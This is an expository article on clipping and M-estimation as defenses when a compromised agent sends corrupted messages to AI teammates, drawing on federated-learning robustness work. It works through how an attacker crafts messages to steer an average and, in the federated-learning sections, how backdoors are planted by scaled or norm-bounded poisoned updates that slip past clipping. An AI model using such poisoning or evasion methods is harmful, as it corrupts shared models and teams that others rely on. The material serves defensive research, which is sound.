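# Clipping and M-estimation as defenses against corrupted teammate messages

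## Why one corrupted message can mislead a team

Clipping and M-estimation combine vectors from several senders so that no single sender can pull the result very far. Clipping shortens a vector that is too long, or moves it closer to a chosen point if it lies too far away. M-estimation, which comes from robust statistics, looks for a central point by minimizing the sum of penalties on its distances to the vectors. With the right penalty, distant vectors count for less. Machine-learning researchers mostly use these methods to train one model across many computers. The methods could also protect a team of AI agents that exchange messages before they act, when one agent is faulty or controlled by an attacker.

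### Messages that nobody designed

Such agents usually learn by multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents act in the same environment and adjust their behavior over many trials to earn more reward. In a cooperative team, they share one reward. Each agent typically sees only a small part of its surroundings, so it benefits from learning what the others see. An engineer could fix the message format by hand, as in robot soccer, where the robots report their position and their distance to the ball. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, left the format open. In their model, CommNet, each agent's neural network outputs a vector (a list of numbers) with no preassigned meaning, which the other agents' networks receive as input. Because every step is differentiable, the training signal passes back through the message to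 the sender's network, so the network learns to send vectors that increase the team's reward.

In one test of CommNet, cars cross a junction while seeing only the 3-by-3 patch of cells around them, and a run fails if any two cars collide. With the simplest network, cars without communication failed in 20.6% of runs, and cars that communicated through CommNet failed in 2.2%. With no vision, CommNet cars still failed in only 10% of runs. That result is impressive but also a bit worrying, because a car that can't see has very little to check a false message against.

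Later methods keep the same outline but vary the details. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) breaks the process into steps. An agent encodes what it observes, sends the result to the teammates it can reach, combines what it receives, and feeds the combination to its policy, the function that picks its action. The combining step is what matters here. In it, the receiver uses a rule called an aggregator to turn $n$ incoming messages $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into one vector.

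CommNet aggregates messages by taking their plain average, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i$. Some methods sum the messages without dividing. Others use attention, which weighs each message by its relevance to the receiver. *TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018) proposed a version in which each message has two parts, a signature and a value. The receiver computes a query vector from its own state and takes the dot product of the query with each signature to get a score. It then scales the scores and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides each result by their total, giving positive weights that sum to one. The policy receives the weighted average of the values.

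Researchers still use both approaches. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) compares them on three maps of a StarCraft benchmark. Attention did better throughout on the hardest map, but on the other two the plain average did about as well once messages could travel far enough through the team. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) proposes an architecture that also weights messages by attention.

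### What the attacker may do

Suppose an attacker controls $f$ of the $n$ senders. A compromised sender may transmit any vector at any time step. The remaining senders are honest, and the receiver does not know which senders are compromised. The literature calls compromised senders "Byzantine", a distributed computing term for the worst kind of failure, in which a machine may do anything.

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly this model. The agents learn in a safe simulation and face the attacker only after deployment. The attacker can then replace fewer than half of the messages a victim receives, with no limit on how much the replacements differ from the originals. Encrypting the channel is not a complete defense, because someone who has hacked an agent can alter its message before it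 is sent. The model also covers broken sensors, which are a milder case.

The attacker here can change a message by any amount, whereas most work on adversarial inputs allows only slight changes to an image or an observation. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, treat this lack of a limit as the defining feature of the setting, in which the attacker reaches only some of the messages but can change those beyond recognition. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, distinguish attackers who alter messages in transit from attackers who inject new ones. The distinction hardly matters for an aggregator, since it receives a list of vectors either way.

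Watching how teammates behave may not help much either. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) designed an attack in which the compromised agent keeps acting in the environment exactly as before and corrupts only its messages.

### How much damage this does

*Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a defense called DMAC and measured how well existing methods withstand attacks without it. One of those methods, T2MAC (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), was tested on 1c3s5z, a map of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge on which nine agents of three types fight an enemy force. T2MAC won 81.2% of its games without an attack and 27.8% under a learned attack.

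The attacker in that experiment was strong because it knew the victims' reward and used reinforcement learning to find the messages that lowered it most. The paper's main text gives no limit on how many messages the attacker could alter, so the drop can't be attributed to a single bad sender. Even when the attacker sent random vectors within the valid range, T2MAC's win rate fell to 32.1%.

T2MAC merges messages with Dempster's rule, a formula for combining beliefs that gives more weight to more certain sources, instead of averaging them. Each message is a list of nonnegative evidence scores, one per action. The algebra of the rule implies that as one sender's score for an action grows without bound, that sender's stated uncertainty goes to zero and the merged belief in that action goes to one, as long as the other sources retain some doubt. One message with a large enough score can therefore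 override the others. The win rates alone are not enough to determine whether the learned attack exploited this weakness.

Xue and colleagues provide cleaner evidence on the effect of a single compromised sender. They picked one agent at random, trained it to send harmful messages, and left the others alone. CommNet's return in a predator-prey game fell by 40% in one version and 33% in the other. TarMAC's success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2% on an easy traffic junction and from 94.9% to 88.75% on a harder one, though results on the harder junction varied enough between runs that the drop is weak evidence on its own. Because the games differ, these results don't show whether averaging or attention is more fragile.

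In that study, CommNet's performance barely dropped early in the attacker's training, when the attacker's messages were little more than noise. The damage came once the attacker had learned to choose messages for their effect. The training also penalized the attacker for sending messages far from the honest ones, so the attacker that caused these losses was more restrained than the one in the threat model.

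Any defense also has to beat the simple baseline of ignoring all messages. Sun, Zheng and colleagues found that under strong attacks, undefended agents sometimes did worse than an agent that did not communicate.

### Five messages

For example, a receiver might get five messages of two numbers each. Four honest teammates send (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (2, 1), and a compromised teammate sends (-20, 0). The average of the honest messages, or honest mean, is (1.5, 0.5), but the plain average of all five is (-2.8, 0.4).

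If the first coordinate stood for steps to the east, every honest teammate would be recommending one or two steps east, and the receiver would walk almost three steps west. (Learned messages seldom have so tidy a meaning, but the arithmetic is the same.)

A compromised teammate that can predict the honest messages can set the average to any target $t$. The honest messages sum to (6, 2), so it sends $5t - (6, 2)$. To reverse the honest mean from (1.5, 0.5) to (-1.5, -0.5), it sends (-13.5, -4.5). Sun, Zheng and colleagues describe the same attack on an agent that steers by the average of the GPS coordinates it receives. The attacker learns to report extreme positions.

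The other aggregators do no better. The plain sum is (-14, 2) instead of (6, 2). Attention outputs a weighted average of the message values, including the corrupted one, and the compromised sender supplies the signature that helps determine its own weight. Suppose the honest signatures all score 0 after scaling and the compromised one scores 3. The corrupted message then gets a weight of $e^3/(e^3+4)$, about 0.83, whereas averaging would limit it to one fifth. The resulting attention output is near (-16.4, 0.1).

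All the remedies start with the receiver measuring how far each message is from a reference point, the vector $v$. The residual of message $i$ is the difference $x_i - v$. With $v$ at (1, 0), the residuals of the honest messages have lengths between 0 and 1.41, and the residual of the corrupted one has length 21. A clipping rule shortens any message or residual longer than the clipping radius $\tau$ to length $\tau$, keeping its direction. Clipping the residuals here with a radius of 2 would leave the honest ones unchanged and cut the corrupted one to less than a tenth of its length.

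### Two ways to say that an aggregator is safe

The breakdown point of an aggregator is the smallest share of compromised senders that can move its output arbitrarily far. For the plain average of $n$ messages it is $1/n$, because one sender can move the average any distance by sending a large enough number. In a larger team, the sender only needs a larger number to move the average equally far.

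Other aggregators tolerate much more corruption. The geometric median is the point with the smallest summed distance to all the messages, and *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces* (2026) notes that attackers can move it at will only if they send a majority of the messages. In the example it sits at about (1.19, 0.49), and it would barely move if the attacker replaced (-20, 0) with (-2000, 0). No sensible rule can tolerate corruption in half the messages, because if half cluster in one place and half in another, there is no way to tell from the vectors alone which cluster is honest.

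But a breakdown point only says whether the damage stays finite. The same work adds that a large minority of outliers can still shift the geometric median significantly. To say how large the damage can get, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, use a criterion called $(f, \nu)$-robustness. An aggregator $F$ satisfies it if, for any $n$ vectors and for every subset $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

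$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \;\le\; \nu \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the vectors in $S$. Take $S$ to be the honest messages, and the condition reads: the squared error is at most $\nu$ times the honest messages' mean squared distance from their own mean. The demand covers every subset because the receiver does not know which one is honest. Small $\nu$ is good.

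In the example, each honest message lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from the honest mean. The plain average lies at a squared distance of 18.5 from that mean, 37 times as large. The attacker can make this ratio arbitrarily large by moving the corrupted message further out, so the average has no finite $\nu$.

No aggregator can guarantee a $\nu$ below $f/(n-2f)$, a lower bound given by Gaucher and colleagues. Suppose $f = 1$ and the five messages are four 0s and one 1. If the honest messages are the four 0s, their mean squared distance from their mean is zero, so the aggregator has to output exactly 0. But the honest messages might equally be the 1 and three of the 0s. Their mean is then 1/4 and their mean squared distance from it is 3/16, so an output of 0 has a squared error of 1/16, a third of the mean squared distance. With five messages and one compromised sender, no rule can therefore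 guarantee a $\nu$ below 1/3. For the honest messages of the running example, that bound corresponds to an error of about 0.41, compared with 4.3 for the plain average.

### Borrowing from federated learning

Most aggregators with guarantees of this kind come from federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one shared model without pooling their data. A central server sends the current model to the clients. Each client uses its own data to compute a gradient, a vector that describes how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters, and sends it back. The server averages the gradients, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process. Researchers have spent years developing more robust alternatives to the average because, as Gaucher and colleagues point out, one Byzantine client can corrupt it arbitrarily and ruin the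 training.

Mathematically, the server and the receiving agent face the same problem. Each receives $n$ vectors, up to $f$ of which may be arbitrary, and should produce an output close to the mean of the honest ones. The inequality above holds for any vectors, so an aggregator that satisfies it for gradients also satisfies it for messages. The honest mean is a sensible target for a receiver like CommNet's, whose policy learned to act on averages of honest messages. It is less suitable for a receiver that uses attention, because that policy expects a weighted average.

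Model parameters are a third kind of vector in this literature, and they are easy to confuse with messages. In some forms of multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents exchange parameters with their neighbors during training. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this case, in which an agent again cannot directly tell which neighbors' contributions an attacker has corrupted. Filtering out extreme parameters helps, but corrupted ones within the accepted range can still bias the result. This finding is about parameters exchanged during training, so it does not show what happens when agents act on each other's messages.

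The rest of the theory does not carry over so easily. A server repeats its estimate over many steps, and the theorems bound the error of the final model. An acting agent feeds the aggregate into a neural network and acts on the output right away. A small error in the aggregate may cause a large loss of reward, especially if it changes which of two actions the agent chooses.

The larger difference is in what the honest senders are trying to do. Federated clients all estimate the gradient of the shared loss, and disagree because their data differ. Even that disagreement limits how many compromised clients training can tolerate. Gaucher and colleagues observe that nobody can tell a Byzantine client from an honest one with unusual data, so every guarantee depends on the honest clients being somewhat alike. They measure part of the disagreement by a number $B^2$, which bounds how fast the spread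 of the honest gradients may grow with the squared length of their mean. No training algorithm can give a useful guarantee unless the fraction of compromised clients, $f/n$, is at most $1/(2+B^2)$. That limit is half the clients when $B^2 = 0$ and a quarter when $B^2 = 2$.

Teammates' messages may differ by design. Das and colleagues imagine a rescue team in which news of smoke coming from the kitchen matters to the firefighter but not to the bomb-defuser. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that many of the vectors their trained cars sent each other were close to zero, while the rest formed distinct clusters. This pattern resembles the case of four zeros and a one, in which every $(1, \nu)$-robust aggregator must output 0, even if the 1 came from an honest teammate who was the only one to see the danger.

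## Clipping the norm of each message

In the example of the five messages, the corrupted one did so much damage because it was long. The simplest remedy is to limit length. The receiver chooses a clipping radius $\tau$ and replaces each message $x_i$ with

$$x_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i\|}\right),$$

where $\|x_i\|$ is the message's length, or norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If the message is no longer than $\tau$, the ratio is at least 1, so the minimum is 1 and the message stays as it is. If it is longer, the ratio is below 1, and multiplying by it brings the length down to exactly $\tau$. Every entry shrinks by the same factor, so the direction does not change. The receiver then averages or sums the results as before.

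With clipping, each sender can add at most $\tau$ to a sum or $\tau/n$ to an average. If $f$ compromised senders all send messages in the same direction, together they can add up to $f\tau$ to a sum or $f\tau/n$ to an average. Adding honest teammates therefore reduces an attacker's maximum influence on an average but not on a sum.

With $\tau = 2.5$ in the example, the honest messages all pass unchanged, because the longest, (2, 1), has length 2.24. The corrupted message (-20, 0) becomes (-2.5, 0). The average of the five is then (0.7, 0.4), so the receiver moves slightly east instead of almost three steps west. This average is about 0.81 from the honest mean, compared with 4.3 before clipping.

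A smarter choice of message would barely have helped the attacker. If no honest message is clipped and the honest mean is $h$, the error is at most $\frac{f}{n}(\tau + \|h\|)$, because each compromised sender replaces one share of $h$ in the average with, at worst, a vector of length $\tau$ pointing the opposite way. Here the bound is 0.82. The attacker also can no longer reverse the honest mean, since cancelling the honest total of (6, 2), which has length 6.3, would take three compromised senders at radius 2.5. This protection depends on the honest teammates agreeing, because if their messages mostly cancel, one clipped message from the attacker can decide the direction of the average.

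Norm clipping does well on one of the two measures of safety introduced earlier but fails the other. No share of compromised senders can move the clipped average arbitrarily far, since its length never exceeds $\tau$ even if all the senders are compromised. Clipping beats the geometric median on this measure only because the receiver confines the output to a ball around zero in advance, wherever the honest messages are. It fails the stricter criterion, $(f, \nu)$-robustness. Suppose the four honest messages are all (1, 0) and the clipped one is (-2.5, 0). The honest messages have no spread, yet the average is (0.3, 0), an error of 0.7, so norm clipping with a fixed radius has no finite $\nu$.

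### What gets through

Clipping leaves a message inside the ball unchanged, however false it is. A compromised teammate could send (-1.5, -0.5), which is the exact opposite of the honest mean and has a norm no larger than that of a typical honest message. The average would then be (0.9, 0.3), an error of 0.63, more than three quarters of the largest error the attacker can cause at this radius.

Length is also a crude measure when messages have many entries. A message of 100 entries, each about 1 in size, has a length of about 10. If the receiver sets $\tau = 10$ to let such messages through, a compromised sender can set one entry to 10 and the rest to 0. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes this weakness in a defense that compares vectors of model parameters by their distance. A policy network that relies heavily on one entry of the aggregated message would be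 exposed in the same way. The receiver could instead cap each entry separately. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of cap on model updates in federated learning, where the cap stopped some of the same attacks as a limit on total length.

### Where zero lies

Norm clipping limits each message's distance from zero, so it works best when honest messages lie around zero. If we add 100 to the first coordinate of each honest message in the example, the messages stay exactly as close together, but their lengths are now between 101 and a little over 102. The receiver needs a radius of about 102.5 to leave them unchanged, and a compromised sender can then send (-102.5, 0) without being clipped. This puts the average about 41 from the honest mean, fifty times the earlier error. Keeping the old radius of 2.5 would be worse, because clipping would move every honest message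 to a point near (2.5, 0), about 99 from its unclipped position.

Zero can be a good point to clip toward when the messages are gradients. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Linear Regression* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) studies a server that fits a linear model to data held by several agents, and assumes that one set of parameters fits all the honest agents' data exactly. At that solution every honest gradient is zero. Near it, honest gradients are short, so if the server limits every gradient to at most the length of some honest one, the attacker's influence also shrinks as training approaches the solution. The argument is weaker when the honest agents' data conflict, because their individual gradients are then not all zero at the shared optimum.

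Model updates also have a natural zero. In federated learning, a client often trains for several steps and returns the difference between its new parameters and the server's current ones. A zero update means no change, so clipping keeps each client's proposed parameters close to the current model.

Learned messages between acting agents have no such guarantee. If a receiver averages its messages and feeds the result into a linear layer, training could add a constant vector to every message and adjust the layer's bias to cancel it. The team would behave identically, but norm clipping would protect it far less. CommNet's trained cars are more encouraging, since many of their messages were close to zero. But the longer messages may be the ones that carry new information, and a tight clipping radius would shorten those first.

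### Clipping, rejecting and normalizing

A receiver could instead discard any message longer than $\tau$. In the running example this works better than clipping because discarding (-20, 0) leaves exactly the honest mean. That advantage disappears if the attacker knows the threshold and sends (-2.5, 0), which has the same effect under either rule. Discarding a long honest message also loses all of its information, whereas clipping keeps its direction and shortens it to $\tau$.

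If the receiver knows $f$, it can discard the $f$ longest messages without choosing a threshold, but it may discard an honest message. If the compromised teammate sends (-2.2, 0), the longest message is the honest (2, 1), so the receiver discards it and keeps the corrupted one. The average of the remaining four is (0.45, 0.25), an error of 1.08. Clipping at 2.5 would have left every message unchanged and given an error of 0.75.

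Gupta and Vaidya compare discarding the $f$ longest gradients with capping them at the length of the next longest. Let $\mu$ bound how fast an honest agent's gradient can change as the parameters change, and let $\gamma$ be the least curvature of the average loss over any $n-2f$ honest agents. Discarding leads to the right answer if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + \mu/\gamma},$$

and capping if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + \mu/\gamma - \gamma/\mu},$$

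a bound they state without proof. Since $\mu$ is never smaller than $\gamma$, discarding tolerates at most a third of the agents being compromised and capping at most half. The advantage fades quickly as $\mu/\gamma$ grows. At a ratio of 4, the limits are 16.7% and 17.4%. Both results concern gradients, and depend on repeated steps toward a common solution.

Normalizing gives every nonzero message the same length. Gupta and Vaidya suggest this as a variant that might tolerate more attackers, because it lengthens short honest gradients without raising the maximum length of an attacker's gradient. In training, a gradient's direction carries much of the information, and the server can adjust the step size separately. The length of a teammate's message, however, may carry meaning. If a teammate with nothing to report sends a vector near zero, normalizing turns it into a full-length message in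 a more or less random direction.

The running example shows that a single test of normalization can be misleading. Normalizing all five messages to length 2.5 gives an average of (1.30, 0.58), which is closer to the honest mean than the clipped average is. But normalizing the four honest messages alone gives an average of (2.25, 0.72), which is far too long. With all five messages, the attack happens to cancel part of the distortion that normalization causes.

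### Norm bounding in federated learning

Before clipping was used against attackers, researchers clipped gradients to keep the training of recurrent networks stable and to protect the privacy of training data, as Gupta and Vaidya note. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested clipping as a defense against backdoors in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, and later papers usually cite them for "norm bounding".

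A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model works normally on most inputs but gives the output the attacker chose when a trigger is present. The trigger might be a white square in the corner of an image, or a natural feature such as the green color of a car, which the model then labels as a bird.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues wanted to stop an attack that uses the same arithmetic as the compromised teammate who sets an average to any target. The attacker trains a model with a backdoor, takes the difference between it and the server's current model, and multiplies that difference by roughly the number of clients. Averaging cancels the multiplication, so the server ends up with something close to the attacker's model. The attack requires an update with a very large norm, which clipping prevents.

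They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients taking part in each round. One of the 30 was an attacker who wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. The attacker knew the clipping radius $\tau$ and trained its update to fit inside it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A radius of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. At that radius, the attacker could move the average by at most $\tau/n = 3/30 = 0.1$ per round. A radius of 5 did not stop the backdoor on its own, but adding a little random noise to the updates helped.

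Other results from the time were less favorable. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), clipping bounds low enough and noise heavy enough to make the backdoor ineffective also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. The difference is probably partly because Sun, Kairouz and colleagues gave honest clients correctly labeled examples of the targeted images, which the earlier work had not done. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) extended their experiment to text. With norm bounding, the backdoors still worked 60–70% of the time on Reddit comments and about 43% of the time on Sentiment140, a set of tweets.

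### Why a backdoor needs so little influence

An attacker who wants to lower a model's overall accuracy has to overcome the honest clients, whose updates correct the model every round on the inputs they all train on. A backdoor only has to change the output on inputs that honest clients rarely see. Their updates do little to correct that change, so small malicious updates can accumulate.

Lycklama and colleagues tested this explanation with one attacker in every round and a radius of 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates. (Defenses often compute the radius from the data; *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) uses the median itself.) Backdoors aimed at common inputs, such as ordinary 7s, succeeded less than 10% of the time throughout training. Backdoors aimed at rare inputs, such as 7s with a European crossbar,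 reached 50% success after 75 rounds. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, the rare inputs were Southwest Airlines planes, and the backdoor took 500 rounds to reach 50%. An attacker who took part in only one round failed with both common and rare inputs.

In the same study, backdoors already had significant success with a radius of 15 times the median length, while attempts to lower overall accuracy began to work only at about 30 times. Baruch and colleagues found a similar gap for model parameters. They shifted parameters by at most 0.2 standard deviations of the clients' values to plant backdoors, and by 1 to 1.5 standard deviations to disrupt training. They attacked aggregators that select or trim vectors, so their numbers don't transfer to clipping.

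Some backdoors barely increase the norm of an update. The attack in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) changes only the vectors that represent a few rare words in a language model. Clipping at a level that preserved normal performance slowed the attack somewhat, but the backdoor eventually became almost as effective as without clipping.

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, tested an attacker that knew the aggregator, its settings and all the honest updates before sending its own. Against norm bounding, the attacker hardly needed this knowledge. It trained an update containing the backdoor and scaled it to exactly the clipping radius. With 20 clients training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, one such client achieved 90.5% attack success while the model kept 87.9% accuracy on normal images. They report that one client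 was enough at any radius that still let the model train well. A radius small enough to stop the attack would greatly reduce the model's accuracy.

This seems to contradict the earlier successes at stopping backdoors with a well-chosen radius. The attacker's share was larger here, one client in 20 rather than one in 30 or 40, but the type of trigger may matter more. Lycklama and colleagues found that adding an artificial pixel pattern to common images made them behave like rare ones, and the backdoor then got past the clipping. Results also differ between digits and photographs. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, tested a backdoor with four attackers among 100 clients. Clipping with a little noise cut the backdoor's success rate to 0.4% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but left it at 71.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs.

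On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum, which keeps only updates that lie close to many others, lowered the attack success rate in that study to 9.4%. It rejected about 95% of the malicious updates, whereas clipping shortened the long ones but admitted them all. Rejection's large advantage was measured against attackers that did not adapt to the defense. The adaptive attacker of Fenaux and colleagues, using a single client, had a 97.3% success rate against Krum, the rule on which Multi-Krum is based.

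All these backdoor results concern model updates or parameters. In a team of acting agents, the receiver computes a new average at every time step, so clipped pushes can't build up over hundreds of rounds unless the receiver has a memory. This helps the defender, but the attacker is likely to control a larger share of the team. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) found that data poisoning meant to degrade a model overall was effective against norm bounding only when attackers controlled a high share of the clients, such as 10%. That is reassuring for a network of a million phones, but one compromised teammate in a team of nine is already 11%. The attacker also may not need to degrade the team's play in general, because a push of $\tau/n$ can be enough to change the receiver's choice when it is nearly undecided between braking and driving on.

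## Centered clipping around a reference point

Norm clipping does badly when honest messages lie far from zero, because the receiver measures every length from zero. The obvious repair is to measure from somewhere closer to the honest messages. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed this for servers that collect gradients, and called it centered clipping. The receiver picks a reference point $v$, clips each residual $x_i - v$ to the radius $\tau$, averages the results and adds that average to $v$:

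$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\right).$$

Centered clipping is norm clipping when the reference point $v$ is zero. When the radius $\tau$ is infinite, it is the plain average for any $v$. If $\tau$ is finite, the output stays within $\tau$ of $v$, whatever the senders do.

### One step

Suppose the receiver in the running example already has a fair estimate of what its teammates will send, and it sets $v = (1.4, 0.5)$ and $\tau = 1$.

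| Message | Residual | Length | Clipped residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (-0.4, -0.5) | 0.64 | (-0.4, -0.5) |
| (1, 1) | (-0.4, 0.5) | 0.64 | (-0.4, 0.5) |
| (2, 0) | (0.6, -0.5) | 0.78 | (0.6, -0.5) |
| (2, 1) | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.78 | (0.6, 0.5) |
| (-20, 0) | (-21.4, -0.5) | 21.41 | (-1.00, -0.02) |

The clipped residuals sum to about (-0.60, -0.02). Adding a fifth of that, (-0.12, -0.005), to $v$ gives (1.28, 0.495). The error is 0.22, compared with 0.81 for norm clipping at radius 2.5 and 4.3 for the plain average.

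The gain comes from the smaller radius. The honest messages lie up to 2.24 from zero but only 0.78 from this reference point, so the receiver can clip much harder without touching them. If clipping leaves every honest message unchanged and the honest mean is $h$, a little algebra gives

$$v_{\text{new}} - h = \frac{f}{n}(v - h) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{compromised}} c_j,$$

where $c_j$ is the clipped residual of compromised sender $j$. One step therefore removes all but a share $f/n$ of the reference point's error, and adds a push of at most $f\tau/n$. The total is at most $\frac{f}{n}(\tau + \|v - h\|)$, which is the earlier bound for norm clipping with the distance from $v$ to $h$ in place of the length of $h$. Here it comes to 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22, so the attacker could hardly have done better with a different message.

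The step also moved the reference point farther from the honest mean, from 0.1 away to 0.22, so this receiver would have done better to ignore the messages. But it has no way to determine that in advance, and it uses its teammates' messages because the honest mean may have moved.

Adding 100 to the first coordinate of every honest message left the output of norm clipping about 41 from the honest mean. If the reference point and the corrupted message also move by 100, centered clipping gives the same error as before, 0.22. If the messages move but the reference point doesn't, the output can move toward them by at most 1.

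### Repeated steps

The receiver can repeat the step on the same five messages, using the last output as the new reference point. This reduces the error when the initial reference point is poor, but slightly increases it when that point is already good. Starting from zero, the error falls from 1.58 to 1.02, 0.62, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.26. Starting from (1.4, 0.5), it rises from 0.10 to 0.22, 0.244 and 0.249. In both cases the output approaches roughly (1.25, 0.494), where the error is 0.25.

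Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, characterize the end point as the $x$ at which the clipped residuals cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - x\|}\right) = 0.$$

In the example, the compromised sender's clipped residual has length 1. The sum of the four honest residuals has a length of four times the distance between $x$ and the honest mean, so the two cancel when that distance is 1/4. If the clipped residuals of $f$ compromised senders all point the same way, and no honest residual is longer than $\tau$, the distance is $f\tau/(n-f)$. The same point minimizes the summed Huber loss of the residuals, so repeated centered clipping is an M-estimator.

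Gorbunov and colleagues used the equation to detect cheating in a system where volunteers train a network over the internet without a trusted server. Each volunteer aggregates one part of everyone's gradients, and a dishonest one could report a false aggregate. To check it, the group draws a random direction after the volunteer has committed to a result. Members don't have to resend the full vectors, because each broadcasts only a single number, the component of its own clipped residual along that direction. These numbers must sum to zero.

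### The 2021 guarantee

Karimireddy and colleagues proved a bound that holds from any starting point $v_0$. Write $\delta = f/n$ for the share of compromised senders and $\bar{x}$ for the honest mean. The theorem assumes that $\delta$ is at most 0.1 and that the honest vectors are independent draws from one distribution. The number $\rho^2$ bounds the expected squared distance between any two of them, so $\rho$ measures how much honest senders disagree. After $l$ steps,

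$$\mathbb{E}\|v_l - \bar{x}\|^2 \;\le\; 3\,(9.7\,\delta)^l\;\mathbb{E}\|v_0 - \bar{x}\|^2 \;+\; 4000\,\delta\rho^2.$$

The first term is what remains of the initial error, and each step multiplies it by $9.7\delta$. With 1% of senders compromised, that factor is about 0.1, so a few steps are enough. With 10% compromised, it is 0.97, and the bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction in the initial squared error only after almost 190 steps.

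The second term never vanishes, and its order cannot be improved. The same work includes a proof that under these assumptions no aggregator can get below an error of order $\delta\rho^2$, however many senders there are. But the constant is large. At $\delta = 0.1$ the bound allows a squared error of $400\rho^2$, or an error of $20\rho$. In the running example, the mean squared distance between two different honest messages is 4/3. If one of ten senders with that spread is compromised, the theorem permits an error of about 23, which is more than the corrupted message's own distance from the honest mean. The second term drops below $\rho^2$ only if fewer than one sender in 4000 is compromised. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to tighten the constants, and the actual errors are usually far smaller.

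The 10% limit matters more for teams, because the proof covers one attacker only if there are at least ten senders, and two only if there are at least twenty. The nine-agent StarCraft team from earlier and the team in the running example are both too small for the theorem to cover any attacker. The theorem also assumes independent draws from one distribution, which suits gradients better than messages. Clients with shuffled data sample from the same source, while a firefighter and a bomb-defuser see different things and report them differently.

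### Where the bound comes from

The proof splits the error of one step into the bias in the honest vectors' average from clipping some of them, the random variation among the honest vectors, and the shift caused by the compromised senders.

Clipping limits the residual from each corrupted sender to length $\tau$, so if a share $\delta$ of the senders are corrupted, they add a squared error of about $\delta^2\tau^2$. A small clipping radius $\tau$ keeps this error low.

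A small radius also clips more honest vectors. Clipping moves an honest vector only if its distance from $v$ exceeds $\tau$, and then by less than that distance. If the reference point is about as close to the honest vectors as they are to each other, clipping moves them by at most about $\rho^2/\tau$ on average. The square of this bound, $\rho^4/\tau^2$, falls as the radius grows.

The two errors are equal when $\tau^2 = \rho^2/\delta$, and each is then $\delta\rho^2$. The random variation of the honest average adds about $\rho^2/n$. If at least one of the $n$ senders is an attacker, then $\delta \ge 1/n$, so this term is also at most of order $\delta\rho^2$. All three terms are therefore within the order that the theorem allows. The right radius depends on $\rho$, which the receiver has to know or estimate.

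One step is sometimes enough for the same reason. If the expected squared distance from $v_0$ to the honest mean is at most $\rho^2$, the balance above applies immediately, with no initial error to reduce. The intermediate steps of the proof then give a squared error of about $30\delta\rho^2$, measured from the mean of the distribution that the honest vectors come from, and this constant is much smaller than 4000.

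The random variation cancels in the average only if the reference point does not depend on the current honest vectors. A reference point fixed in advance satisfies this, but the output of a first step does not. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore split the senders at random. They run the repeated steps on two thirds of the vectors and use the result as the reference point for one last step on the remaining third. With ten messages, that last step would average only three or four. They regard the split as a technicality and expect the method to do about as well without it, but they did not prove this.

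### Small pushes that add up

Even if the damage in each round of training is limited, it can build up over thousands of rounds. The attack of Baruch and colleagues exploits this with small shifts that all point the same way. Each shift stays well within the normal variation between honest clients, so no single round looks suspicious.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a defense can't stop such attacks if its result stays the same when someone shuffles the senders' names in each round. The proof covers medians, trimmed means and Krum when the server applies them to each round separately. It also covers centered clipping, even if it uses its previous output as the reference point, because that output does not record who sent what.

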